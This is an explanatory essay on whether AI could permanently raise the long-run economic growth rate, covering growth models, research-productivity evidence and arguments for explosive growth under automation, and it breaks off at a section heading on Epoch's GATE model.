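# Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Long-Run Growth Rate, and Why Near-Term GDP Forecasts Cannot Tell Us

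## What is the long-run growth rate, and how does it differ from next year's GDP?

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. In the United States it has run at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). At that rate, income per person doubles every 35 years, and the average American is now close to twenty times richer than 150 years ago. Some economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think that AI could raise the growth rate permanently, perhaps by a lot. Others expect AI to make people somewhat richer and growth to then return to its previous rate.

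People in this debate often confuse what will happen to gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, in the next few years with whether AI could change the rate at which living standards rise over generations. They often use evidence about one to answer the other. A forecast of ordinary growth next year and a strong quarter in which firms build many data centres are both weak evidence about whether AI will change the long-run growth rate.

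### What the figures measure

GDP is the value of the final goods and services produced within a country. Statisticians count only final products so that the flour in a loaf of bread isn't counted twice. Every final product has a buyer, even if that is only the firm that keeps it in a warehouse, so adding up spending gives the same total. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, the official American definition, gives both methods. The spending method adds consumer spending, private investment, government spending and net exports (exports minus imports).

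Economists remove price changes from GDP to get real GDP, then divide by the population to get real GDP per person. This is the closest measure in the national accounts to an average standard of living, but it does not show how income is distributed, and it misses most of the value people get from living longer or healthier lives.

A country can raise GDP per person by working more hours or by producing more in each hour. People can only work so many hours, so over generations output per hour, or labour productivity, matters far more. In American businesses outside farming, it has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics explainer *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*

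The same explainer uses three trench-digging firms to distinguish labour productivity from total factor productivity (TFP). Alice has ten workers with hand tools, and they dig a mile a day. Bob has two workers and an excavator, and they also dig a mile a day, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so Bob and Alice spend the same to dig the same distance, and their TFP is equal. Like Bob, Carlos has two workers and an excavator, but his firm digs a mile and a half a day, so his TFP is 50% higher than Bob's. TFP captures this extra output, which the number of workers and machines cannot explain.

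For a whole economy, the handbook chapter BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology* ties the two measures together:

growth of output per hour ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour) + (labour's share of income × growth of workforce skills)

Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income and capital per hour grows by 2.5 percent a year. Investment then contributes one percentage point to productivity growth. If output per hour grows by 2 percent and workers' skills do not change, total factor productivity (TFP) contributes the other point. Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as the growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of measured inputs. It therefore includes the effects of new technology, better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers and capital to more efficient uses.

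### What moves GDP in a quarter, and what moves it over decades

GDP fluctuates around a trend. These fluctuations are the business cycle, the booms and slumps in which firms use more or less of the available workers and machines. Official forecasters estimate the trend as potential GDP, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) defines as the economy's maximum sustainable output.

Over a single quarter, GDP moves mostly because spending changes. If households get a tax cut and spend it, firms bring idle workers and machines back into use, and GDP rises without any new technology. When the central bank raises interest rates, families put off buying houses and firms put off buying equipment. Changes in inventories also affect quarterly growth. A carmaker that sells from stock in spring and rebuilds the stock in summer pulls GDP growth down in one quarter and pushes it up in the next,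 even if its customers buy the same number of cars in both. Consumer spending and investment include imported goods, so statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. An imported computer chip adds to investment and reduces net exports by the same amount, leaving GDP unchanged.

These swings are large compared with the trend. American real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.5 percent in the fourth, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). (An annual rate is the growth a full year would bring at that quarter's pace.) Growth slowed this much even though American technology did not get worse between the two quarters.

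Forecasts for the next two or three years depend mostly on the same forces. CBO (2026) projects real GDP growth of 1.8 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. The 2025 tax and spending law supports growth by drawing in workers and investment, but its boost to demand fades in those years, and lower immigration slows the growth of the labour force. CBO also counts the adoption of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, as a support for growth. Of these factors, only AI adoption bears on the long-run question, and we can infer little about its effect over fifty years from its effect over two.

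Most of this fades over decades. Extra demand can put idle workers and machines to use only until none are idle, and a one-time change to a tariff or tax law eventually stops affecting growth. Long-run growth then depends on the number of people working, their skills, the capital they work with, and TFP. The long American record shows how completely the other influences can fade. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, describes the graph, in which income per person falls in the Great Depression, recovers around the Second World War, and still fits a line of 2 percent growth a year.

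Official projections show a similar trend. FRED's *Real Potential Gross Domestic Product (GDPPOT)* (2026), which reports the CBO's estimates, shows potential GDP still growing by 1.8 percent a year at the end of 2036. That figure is for the whole economy, whereas the 2 percent in the historical graph is per person. If the population grew by half a percent a year, total growth of 1.8 percent would be about 1.3 percent per person.

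### Level effects and growth effects

A new technology can add to income in two ways. A level effect makes the economy permanently richer by some percentage but does not change its later growth rate. A growth effect raises the growth rate, so the gain in income keeps increasing.

Suppose an economy's income per person is 100 today and would grow by 2 percent a year without technology A or B. Technology A raises income 10 percent above that path over ten years, then adds nothing further. Technology B permanently adds one percentage point to annual growth.

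| Years from now | Income with neither | Income with A | Income with B | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 134.1 | 134.4 | 10% | 10.2% |
| 20 | 149 | 163 | 181 | 10% | 21.5% |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 | 10% | 63% |

For the first decade, technologies A and B produce almost the same growth, 2.98 percent a year with A and 3 percent with B. After ten years the two incomes differ by about 0.2 percent, the size of an ordinary data revision. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.5 percent, and by the end of October BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) put it at 2.2 percent. That revision raised the estimated level of GDP by nearly 0.2 percent. The paths diverge noticeably only from the eleventh year, when growth with A drops back to 2 percent and growth with B does not.

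A level effect can still be large. If technology A had made people 50 percent richer over the decade, technology B would have taken more than forty years to raise incomes by as much. Someone who cares about the next generation's income could reasonably prefer the one-off gain.

### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a level effect. Nearly all work needs light, so the bulb spread widely, workers saw better and had fewer accidents, and output per hour rose. Productivity grew faster than usual while bulbs were spreading. Once every workplace had them, the extra growth stopped, but output per hour remained higher.

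The electric dynamo, which turns the motion of something like a steam engine into current, did more than the light bulb. Wires carried the current to motors at the machines, replacing the belts that had passed the motion along in older factories. This saved energy, which was a gain of the light-bulb kind, but it also freed factory owners from the old layout, and they went on to reorganise production around the work. Baily and colleagues treat the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. The dynamo is their example of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it, and keeps getting better itself. Because the technology keeps improving, the size of the gain is not fixed. In computing, for example, a $349 graphics chip delivered 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 one delivered 15.1 trillion in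 2024, so the price per calculation fell 24 percent a year for 17 years.

The compound microscope is an example of a technology that makes research itself cheaper. It helped people make discoveries, and so invent other things. Baily and colleagues call such a tool an invention of a method of invention. Another of their examples is the hybridisation process breeders used to create new varieties of corn.

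The dynamo and the microscope fit only loosely under growth effects. A dynamo sustains faster growth as long as people keep finding new uses for it. When they run out of new uses, growth falls back to its trend, as it did after the light bulb, only later. The microscope fits better because it acts on the process that produces new technology. But making research easier could either raise the growth rate permanently or just bring forward a batch of discoveries, depending on how much harder each discovery makes the next one.

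Earlier inventions give some reason to doubt that AI will change the long-run growth rate. In the published version of his essay, quoted by Conversable Economist, Jones lists electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Many of these were general-purpose technologies, and many also automated part of the work of research, yet apparently none of them changed the long-run American growth rate. Taylor thinks the economy may have needed the whole series of inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent.

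If he is right, the flat line could mean either that great technologies have no effect on the long-run rate or that growth would have fallen without them. The worked example above assumed that growth without AI would hold at 2 percent, but nobody knows that it would. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty about the near future in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a later version of their argument. The gains from earlier kinds of AI and information technology may be fading, in which case generative AI would have to replace them before it could add to the recent pace of growth.

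Baily, Byrne and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both a dynamo and a microscope, and they expect a noteworthy rise in productivity. Their evidence mostly covers the technology's characteristics and who has adopted it, with some field studies of particular tasks, so it supports the classification better than it supports any numerical estimate of the gain. They are cautious about timing. Engineers had the transistor and the basic principles of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity that economists credit to computers came some fifty years later. Their most recent paper (2026), in *Generative AI*, calls the time frame for generative AI "lengthy".

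### Compounding, and growth that speeds up

Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in income if they last. Over 150 years, growth of 1 percent a year multiplies income by about 4.4, growth of 2 percent by 19.5, and growth of 3 percent by 84. The same arithmetic can be used to check bold predictions. Doubling income per person in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the historical pace, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6 percent.

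Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, collects several estimates of growth with AI. The investment firm ARK Invest thinks 7 percent a year is plausible. At that rate an economy doubles every decade, as China's, Japan's and South Korea's did for long stretches while catching up with richer countries, but no economy at the technological frontier has sustained it. The research group Epoch AI has suggested that growth could pass 20 percent once certain conditions hold, which would double output in under four years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next few years. His estimate and Epoch AI's conflict much less than they seem to, because his covers the next few years and Epoch AI's applies only under conditions that today's economy does not meet.

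All of these are single rates. The more radical claim is that growth would not settle at one rate. AI could produce a one-off gain, large or small, after which growth returns to its old pace. It could raise growth to a higher steady rate, say 4 percent. Or AI could help to build better AI, and the growth rate itself could keep rising. Economists call this last case explosive growth, though some writers use the term for any growth above a fixed threshold, such as 30 percent a year.

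The growth rate can keep rising while output stays finite at every date. For example, if growth began at 2 percent and gained a tenth of a percentage point every year, it would reach 7 percent after fifty years, and output would never become infinite. But if each doubling of output took half as long as the one before, starting with 35 years, then 17.5, then 8.75, output would double infinitely many times before year 70. A growth model in which output becomes infinite in finite time has a singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so some assumption in such a model must fail before that date, though the model may still be right that growth would become very fast first.

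Self-reinforcing growth has looked likely before, at the end of the 1960s, but American growth slumped after 1970. Harford notes that the world's population was then growing at close to its fastest ever rate, universities were expanding, and engineers were using computers to design better computers. An economist at the time could have made a respectable case that growth in the leading economies was about to double.

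That one episode does not rule out a different result from machines that can do research. Jones takes the 150-year record seriously but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up. The record does suggest that the early years may not reveal which outcome is under way. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulated one future that ends in a singularity and another in which growth eventually becomes very slow. Output per person was remarkably similar in both for the first 75 years.

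## What sets the growth rate in the long run?

### Why saving more is not enough

*A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956) set out the model from which most later work on growth starts. In it, people produce output with labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). They consume most of the output and invest the rest in new capital. A fixed share of the existing capital wears out every year.

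Extra capital helps less and less if the number of workers stays the same. Two trench-diggers who share an excavator dig faster if their firm buys a second one, but a third would have no driver. Twice as many machines still need twice as many replacements, so as capital builds up, the cost of replacing it catches up with saving. Once all saving goes on replacement, capital per worker stops rising, and so does output per worker.

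Suppose output per worker is the cube root of capital per worker, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and people save 20 percent of output. This economy settles at 8 units of capital and 2 units of output per worker, where saving and wear are both 0.4. If people then start to save 30 percent, saving jumps to 0.6 while wear is still 0.4, so capital grows by 2.5 percent in the first year and output by about 0.8 percent. Output is growing by 0.3 percent a year after twenty years and 0.1 percent after fifty, and it levels off at about 2.45. Higher saving has only a level effect, since income ends up 22 percent higher but growth returns to zero.

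In Solow's model, lasting growth comes from technology, which keeps further investment worthwhile by making workers and machines more productive. The one exception, as de La Grandville shows in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, is that saving can permanently affect the growth rate if capital can replace labour easily enough. This possibility matters more as machines get better at doing people's work.

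### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Solow took the pace of technological progress as given. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, tried to explain it. His three premises were that better instructions for combining raw materials drive growth, that people develop those instructions largely because they expect to profit, and that once someone has paid to develop them, anyone who has them can use them repeatedly at no further cost. Economists call a good with this last property nonrival. Only one crew can use an excavator at a time, but any number of factories can build from the same excavator design.

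In Romer's example, a firm's engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To make twice as many, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also spent twice as long on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, it would have doubled all its inputs and tripled the storage it produced. To show how ideas differ from capital, Jones (2022) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that a million workers need a million computers but only one spreadsheet program. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it.

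Romer also assumed that researchers become more productive in exact proportion to the stock of existing ideas. A fixed number of researchers would then improve technology by the same percentage every year indefinitely, and twice as many would double the growth rate. A permanent research subsidy would therefore raise the long-run growth rate. Romer knew that unlimited growth in his model depended on this assumption, and he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were shrinking.

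Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that evidence from industrial countries contradicted the claim that growth is proportional to the number of researchers. The United States had more than five times as many scientists and engineers doing research as in the early 1950s, yet TFP was growing no faster. Under proportionality, a growth rate of 2 percent should have risen to 10 percent. Jones kept research as the source of growth but dropped the exact proportionality.

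### The idea production function

The equation that resulted, the idea production function, is now standard:

new ideas per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by the level of TFP.
- R is research effort, which in the simplest case is the number of researchers.
- θ (theta) is a constant for how productive research is overall.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, they find only 1.4 times as many, because some of them are working on the same thing.
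- φ (phi) is the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones. Above zero, past discoveries help researchers. Below zero, earlier researchers have taken the easy discoveries and each new one is harder. Romer's case is φ = 1.

The growth rate of ideas, g, is the number of new ideas divided by the number that already exist:

g = θ × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

If φ is below 1, the last term shrinks as ideas accumulate. More researchers raise the growth rate and more ideas lower it, so growth is steady only when the two effects cancel. If the number of researchers grows by n percent a year, R^λ grows by λn percent. If ideas grow by g percent a year, A^(φ − 1) shrinks by (1 − φ)g percent. Setting these equal gives the steady rate:

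λn = (1 − φ)g, so g = λn/(1 − φ)

The long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on θ or the number itself. In the long run, that number cannot grow faster than the population, because the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100 percent. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research produces all the growth, but research subsidies cannot change its long-run rate.

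For example, take λ = 1 and φ = −2, which roughly fits American data, and suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year. The stock of ideas then grows by 4/3, or about 1.33, percent a year. If a government doubled the number of researchers overnight, and that number kept growing by 4 percent a year, idea growth would jump to 2.67 percent. But because ideas would accumulate faster, new ones would also become harder to find faster, and growth would fall to 2 percent after ten years and 1.4 percent after fifty. In the long run, the stock of ideas would be 26 percent larger than without the extra researchers and would again grow by 1.33 percent a year.

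How long such a boost lasts depends heavily on φ. Jones calculated how many years growth would take to fall halfway from 2 percent to a steady rate of 1 percent. It takes 14 years if φ = −2 and 203 years if φ = 0.8, a value that fits computer chips. People living during those two centuries could not easily tell such a level effect from a growth effect.

### Measuring whether ideas are getting harder to find

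The steady rate depends on φ being below 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2020) tests this by measuring research productivity, defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If Romer was right, research productivity should stay constant.

To count researchers, they divided spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They looked at individual products as well as the whole economy because some economists had defended Romer's assumption by arguing that a growing economy keeps adding products. If so, total research could rise while research on each product stayed the same, and whole-economy figures would be misleading.

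| What researchers were improving | Years | Rise in research effort | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy (TFP) | 1930s–2000s | 23 times | 5.1% |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 times | 6.8% |
| Corn seeds | 1969–2009 | 23 times | 9.9% |
| Soybean seeds | 1969–2009 | 23 times | 7.3% |
| Wheat seeds | 1969–2009 | 6 times | 6.1% |
| Cotton seeds | 1969–2009 | 11 times | 3.4% |
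| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9 times | 3.5% |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24 times | 7.2% |
| Breast cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 16 times | 10.1% |

Computer chips are the clearest example. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35 percent a year. That pace barely changed in more than forty years, but Bloom and colleagues added up research spending at 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers and found that the industry needed 18 times as much research by the end to maintain it. Other ways of counting the research gave figures between 8 and 26 times as much.

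For crops, they measured progress by yield per acre on American farms. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5 percent a year, while research into better seeds multiplied. Cotton was a partial exception, because its research productivity rose by 1.3 percent a year when they also counted research on crop protection, such as pesticides.

Research productivity was harder to measure in medicine. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved each year showed little trend while spending on drug research rose ninefold, but that count gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variant. So Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates, and measured research effort by the number of published clinical trials. Each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000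 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. This is the weakest of their measures, because research productivity would seem to fall if researchers simply published more papers from the same amount of work. Productivity in a field can also rise before it falls, as it did in cancer research between 1975 and the mid-1980s.

Across the economy, research productivity fell by a factor of 41, because research effort rose 23-fold while TFP growth slowed. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

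Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy because firms expanded chip research so quickly, even though diminishing returns are much weaker in chips. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by 7 percent a year, so each 1 percent of progress made further progress only 0.2 percent harder, which corresponds to φ = 0.8. For the whole economy, TFP grew by about 1.5 percent a year and research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year, so each 1 percent of progress made further progress more than 3 percent harder, which puts φ below −2.

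### Ideas, or growth?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that conclusion. They object that Bloom and colleagues observed only growth and assumed that ideas move with it. They used census records and patents for American firms between 1977 and 2021 to measure separately how many patents research produces and how much growth those patents produce.

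Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose from 1977 to 2017. They fell only among publicly listed firms, which many earlier studies relied on. A firm that increased its R&D by 10 percent got about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more by the end. Firms whose patents grew faster also continued to see faster growth in sales per worker. Growth weakened in the part common to all firms, regardless of their own patents. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now gain less from one another's ideas.

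Patents cover only some ideas, and those that matter most for growth may go unpatented. The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues defined an idea as a percentage improvement in productivity, and they admitted that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. In Fort and colleagues' data, R&D tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed flat, so both papers find that growth now takes more research, but they disagree about why. If discovery is harder, a large increase in research will run into the same difficulty. If the obstacles come after discovery, in regulation, market structure or how ideas spread between firms, φ may be higher than −2, but more research would not remove them either.

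### If people are the scarce input

Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that growth will slow unless the research workforce keeps expanding. Jones broke down the roughly 2 percent annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s by source. Rising education contributed about 0.5 percentage points, women's entry into paid work added 0.2, and better use of people's talents as discrimination declined added 0.3. The rising share of people doing research contributed 0.7, and population growth contributed the remaining 0.3. These figures are rough, and Jones assumed some of them.

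All of these sources except population growth eventually run out, because years of schooling and the share of people doing research can't rise forever. When they run out, growth in income per person falls to about 0.3 percent a year, and income takes about 230 years to double instead of 35. If Jones is right, the steady 2 percent growth came from a series of temporary gains that happened to add up to about the same amount each decade, rather than from a natural growth rate of the economy.

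There are already signs of a slowdown. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003, but by 2.1 percent a year between 2003 and 2018. Women in rich countries have, on average, fewer than the 2.1 children needed to keep the population stable without immigration. If the number of researchers began to shrink at a steady rate, the stock of ideas would approach a ceiling, and living standards would stop rising even though people kept inventing things.

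Countries could still find many more researchers. Jones notes that fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research, and that women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. He estimates that three times as many researchers would eventually raise income by 44 percent, and seven times as many by 91 percent. Either increase could add a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth for a century, but would raise only the level of income, not its long-run growth rate.

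The other way to get past this limit is for machines to do research. Research effort could then grow as fast as firms could build the machines, regardless of birth rates. How much faster income would grow depends on φ and on which parts of research still need people.

### The argument from very long-run history

Some of those who expect much faster growth think the last 150 years are too short a record. According to *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025), world output grew by about 0.1 percent a year in the seventeen centuries before 1700, a rate that doubles output in about 700 years. Growth rose to 0.5 percent between 1700 and 1820, reached 1.9 percent by the end of the 19th century and averaged 2.8 percent in the 20th. These figures include population growth, and before industrialisation most of the increase in output went into feeding more people. By one estimate,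 an English construction worker earned the same real wage in 1800 as in 1230.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration as a feedback between population and ideas. More people have more ideas, better ideas let farmers grow more food, and more food supports more people. In the simplest version, ideas grow at a rate proportional to the number of people, and population doubles whenever output does. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, the pattern that ends in a singularity.

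Kremer's feedback also helps explain why the acceleration stopped. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points to the demographic transition, when families became smaller as countries grew richer. He dates it to around 1880. After that, higher output no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies settled at a roughly constant rate. If AI systems could do research, more output could pay for more AI systems, which would find more ideas and could restart the feedback. Davidson thinks growth of more than 30 percent a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

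His colleague David Roodman fitted a power law, in which growth speeds up as output gets larger, to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. If the curve continued, output would approach infinity by 2047. Davidson explains that many curves of this kind predict explosive growth soon because world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Extending that pattern gives 30 percent within decades.

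There is good reason to distrust the exact date, because nobody recorded output in 10,000 BC. Economists estimate it from rough guesses about how many people were alive and how little each had to live on, so most of the curve reflects guesses about population. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how much the history proves, but Besiroglu, a research scientist who thinks explosive growth is likely, accepts that old economic data can be unreliable.

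The record could also show a few separate jumps, such as the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, with fairly steady growth in between. A smooth curve drawn through two or three jumps will appear to accelerate, but we can't use it to predict whether or when another will come. Clancy, a more sceptical economist, agrees that growth has sped up before and could do so again. But he notes that economists don't usually attribute the earlier accelerations to a sudden increase in intelligence, so they are imperfect precedents for AI.

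The roughly steady growth of the richest countries is the strongest objection, because those countries have the best data. Jones, in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, finds that American income per person grew by 1.76 percent a year between 1870 and 1929 and by 2.23 percent between 1929 and 2007. That increase is much smaller than the rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Davidson gives more weight to the recent record when forecasting the near future and to the longer record for later dates.

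Besiroglu argues that earlier inventions such as electricity and computers left the long-run growth rate unchanged because none of them could substitute for people, so the number of potential researchers still depended on how many children people had. Clancy is not convinced, because machines took over some mental work long ago, including calculations that people once did by hand.

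## What happens to growth if machines can do all the work of production?

### The input nobody can build

A growing economy can make more of almost everything it uses. If firms want more excavators, manufacturers can build another factory to make them. The supply of workers can't be expanded this way, because raising an adult takes about twenty years, and since the demographic transition families have not had more children as they got richer. In Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their research for general readers, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that labour is probably the only key input that cannot grow in step with the economy.

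Extra machines cannot make up for a shortage of workers, because without extra operators each machine adds less output than the last, as in Solow's model. Rich countries have instead made each worker more productive, by about 2 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025, published 2026) explains why research went that way. The scarcer input limits output, so an invention that makes an hour of work more productive usually earns more than one that does the same for a plentiful machine.

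### Output in proportion to capital

Suppose machines could do every task, including building more machines. Twice as many machines would then produce twice as much, since the extra excavators would no longer lack drivers. Economists write this as

Y = A × K

where Y is yearly output, K is the value of all capital, and A is the output that a dollar of capital produces in a year. (This A is not the stock of ideas in the idea production function, though better technology would raise it.) People invest a share s of output, and a share δ (delta) of the capital wears out each year. Capital therefore gains s × A × K and loses δ × K. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of both capital and output:

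g = s × A − δ

If capital is worth 2.5 times yearly output, then A, the yearly output per unit of capital, is 0.4. With 20 percent of output invested and 5 percent of capital wearing out each year, growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. Doubling either the investment rate to 40 percent or A to 0.8 raises growth to 11 percent.

In Solow's model, saving more has only a level effect. Here it has a growth effect. Raising investment from 20 to 30 percent of output permanently raises growth from 3 to 7 percent, because the extra machines don't need workers. The new growth rate is constant, though. An economy growing at 11 percent doubles every six or seven years and still grows at 11 percent a century later.

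Growth speeds up only if A rises. If A started at 0.8 and rose by 1 percent a year, with 20 percent of output invested, annual growth would climb from 11 percent to 21 percent after fifty years and 38 percent after a hundred. Trammell and Korinek expect A to rise, because once workers no longer limit output, firms have reason to direct their research toward better machines. With A rising this way, output would still be finite at every date. A singularity, in which output becomes infinite by a finite date, requires stronger feedback, such as that in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where A rises with output. Even a weak link between A and output is enough to produce a singularity.

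Full automation does not guarantee fast growth either. The 3 percent in the worked example is close to what rich economies manage now. A could also end up well below 0.4, because the machines that replace workers cost money. Take an economy with output of 100 and capital of 250. If replacing every worker took another 250 of machines, A would fall to 0.2, and with the same rates of investment and wear the economy would shrink by 1 percent a year. No firm would make that switch, so people would keep their jobs. If machine workers were cheap, firms would build many of them and A would rise far above 0.4.

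The most widely used figure for growth after full automation is 18 percent a year, from simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental task a person can.) *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) explains how the simulations produce this figure. Each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, capital wears out at 10 percent a year, and households choose to invest 56 percent of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18 percent. If households invested 20 percent instead, growth would be zero. Latham-Proença uses the 18 percent as a benchmark and says it is not an empirical estimate.

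### How easily must machines replace people?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to describe the range of cases between today's economy and one run by machines. When the elasticity is below 1, both inputs are essential, and adding more of only one soon stops helping. When it is above 1, either input can replace the other well enough for output to keep growing even if only one of them grows. Trammell and Korinek rely on a review of the evidence that puts today's elasticity no higher than 1.

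The number matters a great deal once capital becomes plentiful. The table starts from an economy with one unit each of capital and labour, which are equally important. This economy produces one unit of output and pays half of it to workers. Only capital then grows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the capital | Output with 10,000 times the capital | Workers' share of income with 100 times the capital |
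|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 9% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 5,000 | 1% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never pass 2, however many machines people build. At an elasticity of 2, each extra unit of capital adds at least a quarter of a unit of output, so the economy eventually behaves like Y = AK, with A = 0.25. De La Grandville pointed out this exception to Solow's result.

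Trammell and Korinek conclude that if AI pushes the elasticity above 1, growth will accelerate sharply and labour's share of income will fall towards zero. In rich countries, the growth rate and the labour share have both stayed roughly constant for more than a century.

Wages need not fall when workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2 and capital grows 100-fold, workers' share drops from 50 to 9 percent, but their pay rises 5.5-fold because output grows about 30-fold. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, pay stays the same. Pay can also fall. In Trammell and Korinek's example, better robots draw investment away from the equipment that people use, and wages drop unless that equipment improves fast enough to compensate. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise a little at first and then collapse before automation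 is complete.

### AI workers as a kind of capital

AI workers run on computer chips, so people can build more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that this would restore the feedback Kremer saw in early history, with additional AI workers taking the place of additional children. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises more than 30 percent above its previous peak.

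The main argument that growth would accelerate combines AI workers with research. Doubling all the machines, buildings and AI workers should double output, since an exact copy of the economy would produce as much as the original. Doubling research too would eventually make the stock of ideas about 25 percent larger, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Twice the inputs would therefore give 2.5 times the output. Economists call this increasing returns, and when people reinvest the extra output, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Growth would still accelerate if doubling the physical inputs alone multiplied output by less than 2, as long as it was more than about 1.6. At 1.6, the gain in ideas would bring the total to about 2, and growth would stop accelerating. In the usual notation, output must rise with more than about the 0.68th power of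 the physical inputs.

This argument needs growing output to buy growing amounts of useful research. Erdil and Besiroglu have another that holds technology fixed and asks only how much an AI worker costs. One estimate is that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 chip prices, matching that would cost about $15,000 per worker. They calculate that growth passes 30 percent a year if

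cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is again the share of output saved. At $15,000, the required share is 20 percent, about what Western countries have saved. In the terms of Y = AK, a dollar of capital would have to produce about $1.50 a year, nearly four times as much as in the worked example. The formula ignores wear. If chips and machines lost 30 percent of their value a year, the economy would have to save 40 percent, as some East Asian countries have.

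The result depends heavily on how many calculations a second the brain is estimated to do. At 10^16, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, so a worker that cost $150,000 in 2023 would cost under $10,000 a decade later. They also acknowledge that the calculation leaves out robot bodies.

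They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, and their summary describes the chance of growth of 30 percent or more as "perhaps slightly better than even". They warn against being confident in either estimate, because both extend growth models far beyond the conditions economists have tested them on, and because regulation or slow automation of physical work could spread the gains over many decades.

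### Epoch's GATE model

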